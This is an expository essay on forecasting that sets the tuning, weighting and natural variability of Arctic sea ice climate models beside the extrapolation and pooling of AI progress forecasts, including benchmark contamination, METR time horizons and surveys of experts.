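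A mismatch that remains after tuning is more informative. The IPSL group adjusted its model's parameters as far as it thought reasonable and the model still had too little ice, so something outside those parameters was probably wrong.

A model tuned to match the average ice extent can also lose ice at the wrong rate as temperatures rise. Suppose two models both start with 7 million square kilometres of September ice, but one loses 2 million per degree of warming and the other loses 3 million. The first becomes ice-free (below 1 million) after 3°C of further warming and the second after 2°C, and comparing their starting states would not reveal the difference.

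### Benchmarks that developers train towards

AI developers can change the quantity that forecasters extrapolate, whereas Arctic ice does not change to suit a climate model. Once a benchmark becomes prominent, developers have reason to train on similar tasks. Its questions and answers may also end up in the training text by accident, which researchers call contamination. Either way, scores can rise faster than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

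SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks came from real problems in open-source software. The AI model received the code and a description of the problem, and automatic tests checked its fix. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software developers screened the tasks for fairness. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test. It had found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. The models had evidently seen those tasks in training.

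OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the benchmark had cancelling errors of its own, and readers could not tell from a score of 80% how large either error was.

METR instead asked whether the maintainers of these software projects would accept the fixes that passed. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already adopted. The AI agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so the result does not set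 a limit on what they could do.

For a forecast, it matters whether the gap between score and usefulness is growing:

trend in scores = trend in usefulness + trend in the gap

A constant gap between the measured and useful time horizons only delays the forecast. If the useful horizon is always a quarter of the measured one and horizons double every four months, the useful horizon lags by two doublings, or eight months. If the gap widens, the fitted slope is too steep and the error grows with every year of extrapolation. METR's data suggested that acceptance by maintainers was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but that estimate is much less certain than the gap itself.

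### Choosing the curve after seeing the data

Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends usually look at the data before choosing which benchmark to plot, when to start the fit and what kind of curve to use. These choices tune the forecast to the past record, but they don't appear in the formula, which for a line has only two parameters, a level and a slope.

When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months from 2024 onwards. The best model's horizon was then about an hour. At the slower rate, horizons would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2029, and at the faster rate in the late summer of 2027. Both windows were reasonable choices, since the longer one had more data and the shorter one reflected how developers had recently been training their models.

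The shape of the curve matters even more. Some forecasters assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. The table compares a fixed doubling time of four months with one that starts at four months and shrinks by 10% at each doubling.

| Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Months needed, fixed doubling time | Months needed, shrinking doubling time |
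|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 12 | 11 |
| 6 | 64 times | 24 | 19 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 80 | 35 |

After a year the curves are only a month apart, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's measured horizon. The curve with a fixed doubling time keeps growing indefinitely, while the one with a shrinking doubling time reaches infinity after 40 months. A record of only a few doublings is too short to settle the choice between them, so a forecaster who prefers one curve is mostly expressing a view about the future.

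Trying many combinations also makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance. Three benchmarks, four start dates and three curves give 36 possible forecasts. If each had an independent 5% chance of fitting well without reflecting a lasting pattern, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The combinations share data, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. A reader who sees only the chosen chart is likely to assume it was the only one tried.

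Climate modellers face the same temptation, but each attempt takes more computing than refitting a line, which a forecaster can do in seconds. Roach and colleagues ran two trials, and the one that used less computing needed 580 simulated years to tune four parameters.

### Replacing the test

Test makers have to replace a benchmark when most models score near 100%, because it no longer distinguishes between them. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder successor, on which the same models scored considerably lower. Anyone who joined the two series would see scores drop sharply and then rise at a different rate.

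METR has avoided such a break by keeping the same unit, hours of skilled human work, and remeasuring older models when it adds tasks. Adding tasks still affects the trend. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people more than eight hours. Although no model had changed, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 to about 131 days.

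The way test makers pick new tasks can bias a trend. If they keep the tasks that today's best models fail, they will include some that those models failed by bad luck or for some narrow reason. The next models will pass many of these, so scores will rise quickly at first even if general ability improves no faster than before. Choosing tasks before seeing any model's results avoids this, but may include many that are too easy.

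### When adjustment helps

A model's default settings are also somebody's choices, so they are not a neutral starting point. In HadCM3, one parameter sets how readily the ocean passes heat to the ice. The algorithm raised it from 2.5 to 9.1 (in units of 0.00001 square metres per second). Later British models use a formula that implies a value of at least 15, so tuning had moved the parameter in the same direction as the improved physics. Without tuning, the Hamburg group would have had to use a model with a climate sensitivity of 7°C.

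The same holds for AI forecasts. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed algorithms would improve more slowly than they did, and a forecaster who refused to revise that assumption for fear of fitting the past would have kept a known error. METR's faster trend, from the short window, turned out closer to the 131-day doubling time that METR later estimated with more tasks and newer models. A forecaster who refused to adjust would have kept a slope that included the much slower progress of the early years.

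The case for an adjustment is strongest when evidence other than the fit supports it. Measurements of real snow and ice limited how bright Kay and colleagues could make the snow in their model, and the IPSL group wanted more ice but stopped at values it could defend. Independent estimates of spending on computing power can similarly limit an AI forecast. But no measurement outside the trend shows whether doubling times should shrink by 10% with each doubling, by 2% or not at all. Forecasters can at least publish the alternatives they rejected, as Mauritsen and colleagues did when they compared three plausible tunings of one model. They can also leave the most recent data out of the fit and use it for a hindcast.

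## Equal weight for forecasts that share assumptions

Even after tuning, several dozen climate models disagree about when the Arctic will lose its summer ice. Researchers who need a single projection usually average the models with equal weights, which they call model democracy. Organisers of AI surveys do something similar when they report the median answer. Equal weights work well if each forecast is based on separate evidence. If many share a mistake, the average reflects it and looks better supported than it is.

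### Four assumptions behind equal weights

In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) describe the assumptions behind model democracy, the practice of giving every model equal weight. It assumes that the models are reasonably independent and equally plausible, that they scatter around reality, and that the range of their projections represents the real uncertainty. None of these assumptions is strictly true.

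Climate models are not independent of one another, because modelling centres share ideas and code. Few centres have the resources to develop every part of a model, so they borrow parts or write them jointly. According to *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of climate model output for machine learning, the model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as the British HadGEM3 family. Several centres use the sea ice model CICE, so a fault in CICE would affect all their projections. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* describes an analysis that grouped the CMIP3 models by similarity. Models from the same institution, or with versions of the same atmospheric model, mostly fell into the same group.

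Unequal numbers of runs can distort an average further. Some CMIP6 models have a single run in the archive, while EC-Earth3-Veg has up to 97. Averaging over runs instead of models gives EC-Earth3-Veg up to 97 times the weight of a model with one run. Schmidt's comparison of the three CMIP generations weighted runs equally, so the models with the most runs influenced its averages most.

The models also differ in plausibility. In the collection that Knutti and colleagues used, some models had almost no September ice in today's climate, and others had more in 2100 than the real Arctic has now. Averaging the two groups gives a moderate amount of ice, but neither group is useful for predicting when the Arctic will have an ice-free summer.

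The models also have common faults, so their results do not scatter evenly around reality. Diebold and Rudebusch found that 32 of 37 CMIP5 models lost less September ice per tonne of CO2 than the real Arctic. If each model had independently been as likely to lose too much ice as too little, the chance of 32 or more losing too little would be about 4 in a million. Natural variability in the single observed record could shift all 37 comparisons in the same direction, but it explained little of the gap.

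The range of the projections is not a probability range. It may be too wide, because it includes unrealistic models, or too narrow, because every model lacks the same process. The collection consists of whatever models the centres had the money and interest to run, and nobody designed it to cover the possibilities. Weigel notes that adding or removing a model can change the estimated uncertainty considerably.

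### How much averaging can correct

Weigel gives an identity for the error of an average:

(1/n) Σ (mᵢ − x)² = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − M)² + (M − x)²

Here the mᵢ are n forecasts, M is their average, and x is the outcome. The left side is the average squared error of the individual forecasts. The right side is the spread of the forecasts around their own average plus the squared error of that average. Averaging therefore reduces the squared error by exactly the spread.

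Suppose one person predicts that an AI model will score 30% on a test, another predicts 50%, and the model scores 45%. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125, while their average prediction of 40% has a squared error of 25. If they had instead predicted 30% and 32%, averaging would have barely helped, because the two predictions would have been so close together. Their squared errors would average 197, and their average prediction would have a squared error of 196.

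Shared errors have the same effect in a larger group. If all the forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasts are worth 2.7 independent forecasts, and a hundred are worth 3.3. Adding 90 people who have read the same material hardly improves the average, though it makes the survey look much more authoritative.

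### Weighting for skill and duplication

Knutti and colleagues propose giving less weight to models that match observations poorly and to models that largely duplicate others. Before rescaling, the weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

where the sum runs over every other model j. Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. Researchers measure both distances on features that matter for the projection. They also choose the constants σ_D and σ_S, which set how quickly weight falls with distance from the observations and how close two models must be to count as similar.

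The numerator measures skill. It is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 for a model at a distance of σ_D, and 0.02 for one at twice that distance. If σ_D is very large, all models score about 1 and the scheme returns to model democracy, while a very small σ_D gives a few models nearly all the weight.

The denominator corrects for duplication. If a model resembles no other, every term in the sum is close to zero and the denominator stays near 1. If two models are identical, the distance between them is zero, so the term is 1 and the denominator is 2, and each model gets half the weight it would have had alone. Researchers then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. Adding an exact copy of a model leaves the projection unchanged. Repeated runs of one model count as near-copies, so researchers can keep all of them.

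Knutti and colleagues applied the formula to CMIP3 and CMIP5 runs with moderate future emissions. They judged each run on four features from 1980 to 2013: the average September ice extent, its trend, the average temperature in each month, and the year-to-year variation in monthly temperature. Past ice loss should be relevant to future loss, because a model with a stronger albedo feedback loses ice faster in both periods.

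With equal weights, the range of projected ice in 2100 was too wide to support a conclusion. With the new weights, the ice declined faster and the range narrowed. September was nearly ice-free by 2100, with a very likely range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. Weighting by any one of the four features alone gave a decline similar to the one with equal weights, or faster. The width of the range depended on the parameter σ_D, which was set at 0.37 after the method was tested on the models themselves. With only one model per institution, the same test gave 0.57, which would widen the range by about 20%.

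The faster decline should be treated with some caution, because the period used for the weights ends a year after the record low of 2012. Knutti and colleagues suspected that natural variability had contributed to the rapid loss, and warned that weighting by the observed trend alone could overestimate the forced trend. The later slowdown in ice loss supports this warning. Collins (2017), in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, noted that their result resembled the sea ice projection in the IPCC's previous assessment report. Gavin Schmidt (2021), in *#NotAllModels*, called the IPCC projection overfitted because it had not properly accounted for internal variability. The 2017 weights used three features besides the trend, so this criticism may apply less to them.

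### Two similar forecasts and one independent one

The same formula can combine AI forecasts. Suppose two forecasters predict human-level AI in 2029 and a third predicts 2040. The first two extend the trend in METR's time horizons and differ only in small choices. The third uses unrelated data and a different argument. All three methods have fitted past data equally well.

With equal weights, the average date is (2029 + 2029 + 2040)/3, or about 2033. In the formula, the numerators are the same for all three forecasts and cancel out. If the two 2029 forecasts are exact copies, each has a denominator of 2, and the 2040 forecast has a denominator of 1. After rescaling, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the average is 2034.5. If the 2029 forecasts are close but not identical, they get slightly more weight and the average is about 2034.

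The table shows how the result changes with the forecasts in the collection.

| Forecasts | Equal weights | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies at 2029, one independent at 2040 | 2032.7 | 2034.5 |
| Three copies at 2029, one independent at 2040 | 2031.8 | 2034.5 |
| One independent at 2029, two copies at 2040 | 2036.3 | 2034.5 |
| Two copies at 2029 that fit the past perfectly, one independent at 2040 that misses it by σ_D | 2032.7 | 2032.0 |

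Correcting for duplication makes the date later when the early forecasts are the copies and earlier when the late forecasts are, so it doesn't inherently favor long or short timelines. In the last row, the independent forecast gets less than a third of the weight because its poorer fit outweighs its independence.

The formula can also widen the spread of dates. In the first row, the standard deviation rises from 5.2 to 5.5 years because the weights are now split evenly between two distant dates. None of the forecasters expects human-level AI in 2034 or 2035, so reporting the two dates with their weights is more informative than reporting the average alone.

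The hard part of weighting AI forecasts is measuring S. Knutti and colleagues worried that two independent models could lose weight unfairly if both came close to reality and so resembled each other. In their data the risk was small, because models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other. AI forecasters face a bigger risk if they measure similarity by date. When two people arrive at 2029 by unrelated reasoning, their agreement should strengthen our confidence in that date. Forecasts that derive different dates from the same chart may still share its errors. S should therefore depend on how much data and reasoning the forecasts have in common.

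### When weights do harm

Weighting forecasts helps only if researchers can tell which ones are better. *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (Weigel, Knutti and colleagues, 2010) uses a simple model of climate projections to show that wrong weights can lose more information than ideal weights would gain, especially when internal variability is high.

Suppose two independent forecasts have typical errors of one year and two years. Equal weights give an average squared error of 1.25. The best possible weights, 0.8 for the better forecast and 0.2 for the worse, reduce it to 0.8, but swapping them by mistake raises it to 2.6. Compared with equal weights, the mistake adds three times as much squared error as the right choice removes, so these weights are worth using only if the forecaster is more than 75% sure which forecast is better.

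Seasonal forecasters can acquire that confidence because they can check their models against many past seasons. In a test Weigel reports with two seasonal temperature models, weights derived from 40 years of hindcasts beat equal weights, but weights derived from less than 20 years did worse than equal weights. Climate modellers have no comparable record of forecasts decades ahead, and they have already used many of the observations for tuning. Natural variability can also hide which model is better. The ice trends of CCSM3's runs varied widely, so a score based on the trend would rate some runs far above others even though their physics was identical.

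Knutti and colleagues reply that irrelevant features produce random weights, which do little harm in a large collection of models. They are just as worried about keeping equal weights when researchers know that poor models are biasing the result. Their reply is weaker for AI, where there may be only a few distinct forecasts and random weights could change the combined forecast substantially.

#### Models that warm too much

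CMIP6 made equal weights harder to defend because some of its models, known as "hot models", warm more in response to CO2 than other evidence supports. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of the CMIP6 models have an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5°C. A review of temperature records, past climates and physical processes had put the very likely range at 2.2°C to 4.9°C. Several hot models also reproduced historical temperatures poorly.

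Equal weighting had caused less trouble with the CMIP5 models because their sensitivities, 2.1°C to 4.6°C, matched the range that scientists considered reasonable. Schmidt calls this a coincidence. The match made equal weighting look sound until the set of models changed.

To project warming, the IPCC's 2021 report combined a simple climate model that matched the best estimate of climate sensitivity with studies that weighted models by their agreement with past warming. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C below the unweighted CMIP6 average, depending on emissions. Schmidt wrote that the report had finally ended model democracy, the practice of weighting all models equally. But *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) still describes it as the prevailing practice, and finds no consensus on how to use observations to constrain projections more broadly.

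Researchers can approximate the IPCC's results by dropping models whose sensitivity falls outside a chosen range. One such screen discards 40% of the models based on their transient climate response, the warming at the moment CO2 has doubled after a gradual rise. This could make sea ice projections worse. Many of the models with realistic ice loss had it only because they warmed too much, so removing them would leave many models whose ice responds too weakly to warming. On average, the remaining models would then warm by the right amount but lose ice too slowly.

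Carbon Brief also describes a way to keep every model. Researchers compare the Arctic in each model at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, rather than in the same year. This removes errors in how fast the models warm and leaves only the differences in how the Arctic responds. AI forecasters could similarly ask what people expect AI to do at a given level of effective compute, and ask separately when developers will reach it.

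Different weighting methods can also shift estimates in opposite directions. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) weights 37 CMIP6 models by how well they match observed temperatures. Its average estimate of the warming per tonne of CO2 is higher than the IPCC's, with less uncertainty. The method did well in tests on held-out data, but the main analysis covers only 2016 to 2024 and counts ACCESS-CM2 and two HadGEM3 versions as three separate models, although they share an atmosphere model.

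### How pooled forecasts of AI have done

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts. The pooled human forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

AI was such an area in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The organisers gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts and encouraged them to persuade one another. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

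| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI all four times. Faster progress in language models than they expected would cause all four misses, so these are not four separate pieces of evidence against the forecasters. Participants also overestimated how much CO2 machines would capture from the air by 2024 and how cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity would become, so they did not simply underrate technology in general.

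Across all the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median removed the participants' individual errors, but on AI it left the error they shared.

#### A more optimistic crowd

The organisers of a survey for 2025 recruited a different group, 421 people who came mostly through social media and the newsletter of the website AI Digest. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The aggregate was the median of each person's median, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI compared the results with what happened by the end of 2025.

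| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
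| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median was about right on most of the benchmarks, and its errors went in both directions. Its largest miss was on revenue. The survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Pooling the forecasts could not remove this error, because every respondent who multiplied the supplied figure by an expected growth rate shared it. Many respondents also underestimated growth, assuming revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew nearly fivefold. Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct starting figure would have produced only $19.2 billion.

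A shared argument can also mislead forecasters, as it did with Cybench. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because the results might attract scrutiny. The argument was plausible, and it lowered their forecasts together.

This crowd forecast AI progress more accurately than the tournament's participants did, but the comparison is an imperfect test of skill. Its members forecast only one year ahead, and they already expected fast progress. Such a group will look skilful when progress is fast, just as a model that simulates too much warming can match a period of rapid ice loss.

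#### The latest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI researchers, industry figures, economists and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as AI that outperforms a strong human professional at almost all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The middle half of the forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

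The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 2030 for a milestone that sounds at least as demanding, so the two pooled medians differ by about 20 years. The choice of forecasters clearly matters more here than the number of forecasters.

The panel's near-term forecasts look low again. In late April, AI models could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

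Another milestone came sooner than the panel had suggested. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. In a wave published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. In July, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Parity falls short of beating the baseline, and some panellists had argued that the benchmark favours AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists their objections, which include that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024 and that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat it by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

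Superforecasters have been moving towards the experts in how they rate AI's expected impact by 2040. On the panel's ten-point scale, the gap between the two groups' averages shrank from 0.36 points in mid-2025 to 0.17 in spring 2026. Both groups may have learned from the same events, which would be a good reason to converge. But they can also read each other's published forecasts, and if that is why they converged, their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

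### What today's AI forecasts have in common

So far, how well people predicted the recent past gives little basis for weighting their long-range AI forecasts differently. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The numerator of the formula, which measures past accuracy, is therefore nearly equal for everyone, and the main thing left to correct is duplication among the forecasts.

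Collins remarked that sea ice is an easy case for weighting models, because their errors in today's ice are closely related to their errors in future ice. Rainfall is much harder, since models can disagree even about whether it will rise or fall. AI timelines look more like rainfall, because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still have timelines decades apart if only one of them believes that high scores lead quickly to useful work.

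The table traces where several AI forecasts get their data, and which other forecasts would share an error in them.

| Forecast | Main inputs | Also affected by the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | Spending, chip prices, early estimates of algorithmic progress, biological estimates of the computation needed | Davidson's extended version |
| Crox's update | Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates | Other forecasts that use Epoch AI's estimates of compute or algorithms |
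| Extended time horizons | METR's tasks and human completion times | Panel forecasts that start from METR's latest figure |
| Survey for 2025 | Benchmark scores and baselines printed in the survey | All its respondents |

Cotra's and Crox's forecasts share a framework, even though their dates, around 2050 and 2030, seem to disagree. If that framework misjudges how much computation human-level AI needs, both dates are wrong.

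Forecasters can also share a method. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes the good record of many AI forecasters to taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo adds that they did worse on politics and culture, which will increasingly shape what happens with AI. If so, the group's record is good evidence for one method in one field, and each additional forecaster who uses that method adds little evidence.

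Many short timelines also rely on the argument that AI will speed up AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that the institute designed around this mechanism. About half of the survey for 2025 also concerned benchmarks related to AI research. If a shortage of computing power prevents the acceleration, many early dates will be wrong together. Forecasters with late dates can also share an assumption, for instance that companies will adopt AI as slowly as they adopted earlier technologies, so their agreement should be discounted in the same way.

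Forecasts that share data should not always get less weight, however. Most climate studies use the same satellite record because it is the best one available, and using a worse one for the sake of independence would not improve them. The weight should depend on how likely the shared data are to be wrong. That risk is greater for METR's time horizons, which depend on a small number of long tasks, than for spending on training runs, which analysts can check independently.

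Forecasts by AI models may increase the overlap in assumptions. An AI forecaster is usually a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides its research (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Dozens of forecasting products may therefore depend on a few underlying models, which have learned from much the same text. Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has published AI risk estimates from an ensemble of leading language models (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Agreement within such an ensemble is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people working separately.

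Organisers can check which AI forecasters deserve more weight, at least on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares two ways of pooling AI bots in a tournament against a team of ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots, weighted equally, finished 12.08 points behind. Many questions in this setting resolve within months and show which bots forecast well, but forecasts of human-level AI offer no such feedback until the event happens.

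## Natural variability and the spread of model runs

Sea ice projections would still vary if the models were weighted perfectly, because part of the spread comes from chance. Even two runs of a flawless model would project different amounts of ice for the next decade. When a model and the real Arctic differ, researchers therefore have to work out how much of the mismatch comes from chance and how much from error.

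### The real Arctic is one run

Notz (2015), in *How well must climate models agree with observations?*, compares checking a climate model against observations to testing a computer model of a die. If the die model produces a 1 and two 3s, and a real die then shows a 6, the model may still be perfect.

The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg contributed three runs of one climate model to CMIP5. The runs started from very slightly different states in 1850. Between 1979 and 2012, Arctic sea ice grew in one run and shrank about as fast as observed in another. Shortly after 2012, the two runs were almost identical. Anyone who judged the model only by the run in which the ice grew would have rejected it.

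The size of natural fluctuations is hard to estimate. Researchers had estimated it from the scatter of the observed record around its trend, or from the few runs available for each model. Notz argued that both methods gave underestimates. In a new set of 100 runs of the Hamburg model, the 30-year trends varied more than all the CMIP5 trends Notz had used to estimate internal variability. Notz estimated that the same greenhouse gases could have produced twice the observed rate of ice loss, or even a slight gain. This range is generous, because a model that exaggerates natural fluctuations widens it.

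### What a wide range can hide

Runs from many models vary for two reasons:

variance of all trends = variance within each model + variance between models

The spread of trends across model runs comes from internal variability and from disagreement between models about the forced response. Because the models disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Suppose the trends have a standard deviation of 0.2 million square kilometres per decade within a model, and the forced trends have a standard deviation of 0.4 million across models. The combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.4²), or 0.45 million. If the real ice shrinks 0.8 million per decade faster than the average run, the observed trend is 1.8 standard deviations from the average, which looks unremarkable. Measured against internal variability alone, it is four standard deviations away, so the average forced response is almost certainly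 too weak. If modellers then corrected some of the outlying models, the range would narrow and the observation might fall outside it, even though the models had improved.

In Notz's study, CMIP5 runs with high emissions first became ice-free in the Arctic anywhere from 2005 to after 2100, while runs of a single model typically differed by about 20 years. Whichever year between 2020 and 2080 turns out to be right, only six to eight of the 28 models will be consistent with it, so about 20 will have been wrong even though the full range included the true date.

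Surveys about AI can give the same false comfort. The median date for AI that outperforms people was 2030 in the survey for 2025 and about 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. If such AI arrived in 2040, the date would fall between the two medians, but both would be wrong by about ten years.

A model can also match one observation by chance and fail on another. In *Simulated Arctic sea ice and ocean change*, Alexandra Jahn compared satellite data with 40 runs of the American model CESM1. The observed September trend was within the range of the runs, but the model's average ice extent was wrong, and it lost ice too slowly in winter and early summer.

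Observed ice loss in the middle of the range of model runs doesn't prove that the models are good, either. If natural variability made the real ice loss unusually large, good models should reproduce it only in a few extreme runs. Notz therefore pointed out that CMIP5's closer match to the observations could, in principle, mean that its models were worse than those of CMIP3.

### How much of the early gap was chance

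After the record low of 2007, the ice barely changed for several years. Neil Swart and colleagues, including Jahn and Jennifer Kay, asked how often climate models simulate such periods. University of Colorado Boulder's *Erratic as normal* (2015) reports that any seven-year period had a 34% chance of no ice loss and a 5% chance of a loss as fast as that of 2001 to 2007. About 5% of the simulations had 20-year periods without loss.

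A seven-year period without ice loss is almost certain to occur eventually. A 35-year record contains five non-overlapping seven-year periods. If each independently had a 34% chance of showing no loss, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.66⁵, or 87%. Some commentators nevertheless took the pause of 2007 to 2013 as evidence against human-caused warming. Others had speculated from the sharp decline before it that summers might be ice-free by 2015.

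The oceanographer Rong Zhang analysed 3,600 simulated years of Arctic climate and found three natural influences on summer ice: heat carried north by the Atlantic, heat from the Pacific, and winds that push ice out of the central Arctic. *Natural variability could slow the pace of Arctic summer sea ice loss* (McSweeney, 2015) reports that all three were then adding to the loss. Zhang warned that extrapolating the short record would overestimate future changes, and that a reversal of these influences could delay the first ice-free summer.

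McSweeney put natural variability's share of the decline at about half, though it differs by region. In a 2019 study, England, Jahn and Polvani used the 40 CESM1 runs to estimate that internal variability caused more than 60% of the late-summer loss in the Kara Sea, north of western Siberia, but less than 10% in the East Siberian Sea.

The main objection is that the CMIP5 runs with realistic ice loss had warmed far too much, as Rosenblum and Eisenman showed. Jahn agreed that this suggests the models' ice responds too weakly to warming. But global warming over 35 years also includes natural fluctuations, so the same amount of warming can come with different ice trends.

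The later slowdown helps to separate chance from weak model sensitivity as explanations for the early gap. If weak sensitivity were the only cause, the real ice should have kept shrinking faster than the simulated ice after 2007. Instead, it shrank more slowly than in most models. Chance probably explains a substantial part of the early gap, and weak sensitivity may explain much of the rest.

### The slowdown in large ensembles

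England and colleagues tested whether models can reproduce the slowdown of 2005 to 2024. They used 14 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6, each with at least ten runs per emissions scenario and one with 100. They counted a run as showing a slowdown if its September ice shrank by less than 0.29 million square kilometres per decade, the smaller of the two observed trends. Counting every run without a statistically significant decline instead gave similar results.

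Averaged across the models, the chance of such a slowdown was nearly 20%. Swart and colleagues had found 20-year pauses in only about 5% of simulations, but they looked for periods with no loss at all. England and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they left out models with unrealistic climate sensitivity or past ice.

To stop the largest ensembles from dominating the average, they weighted each model and scenario by

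w = √n / √s

where n is the number of runs for that scenario and s is the number of scenarios for that model. The formula comes from *Supporting Information for "Minimal Arctic sea ice loss"* (2025). If a model has the same number of runs for every scenario, its total weight is the square root of all its runs. One Hamburg model with 300 runs therefore counts about four times as much as a model with 20 runs, instead of 15 times as much.

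The chance varied widely around the average, from 0% to about 40% depending on the model. Only UKESM1-0-LL and CanESM5-1 had no run with such a slowdown. Both have high climate sensitivity, so greenhouse gases melt their ice too fast for natural fluctuations to offset the loss. The lack of slowdowns is further evidence against models that warm too much, but it doesn't prove that these models can't produce one. UKESM1-0-LL had 47 runs across its scenarios. If its true chance of a slowdown were 6%, 47 independent runs would still include none about 5% of the time.

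#### How long the slowdown could last

England and colleagues then looked at later years in the runs that had a slowdown. The slowdowns had a nearly 1 in 2 chance of continuing for five more years and a 1 in 4 chance of continuing for ten, with large differences between models. The team counted a slowdown as continuing if the trend measured from 2005 stayed above the same threshold. A 25-year trend changes slowly, so a slowdown could meet this definition even if the ice declined noticeably in the last few years.

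Multiplying the 20% chance of a 20-year slowdown by the 25% chance that it lasts another ten years gives a rough 5% chance of a 30-year slowdown. The 25% may be too high, because it comes only from models with at least five slowdown runs, which simulate slowdowns slightly more often than the full set. Polvani, England and Screen (2025) put the chance of ten more years at roughly 30% in an earlier conference abstract, *A surprising, but not unexpected, multi-decadal hiatus in Arctic sea ice decline*.

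Two of the next five years have passed. The minimum was the same in 2025 and 2026, and Thoman notes that it was still nearly 15% lower than in any year before 2007.

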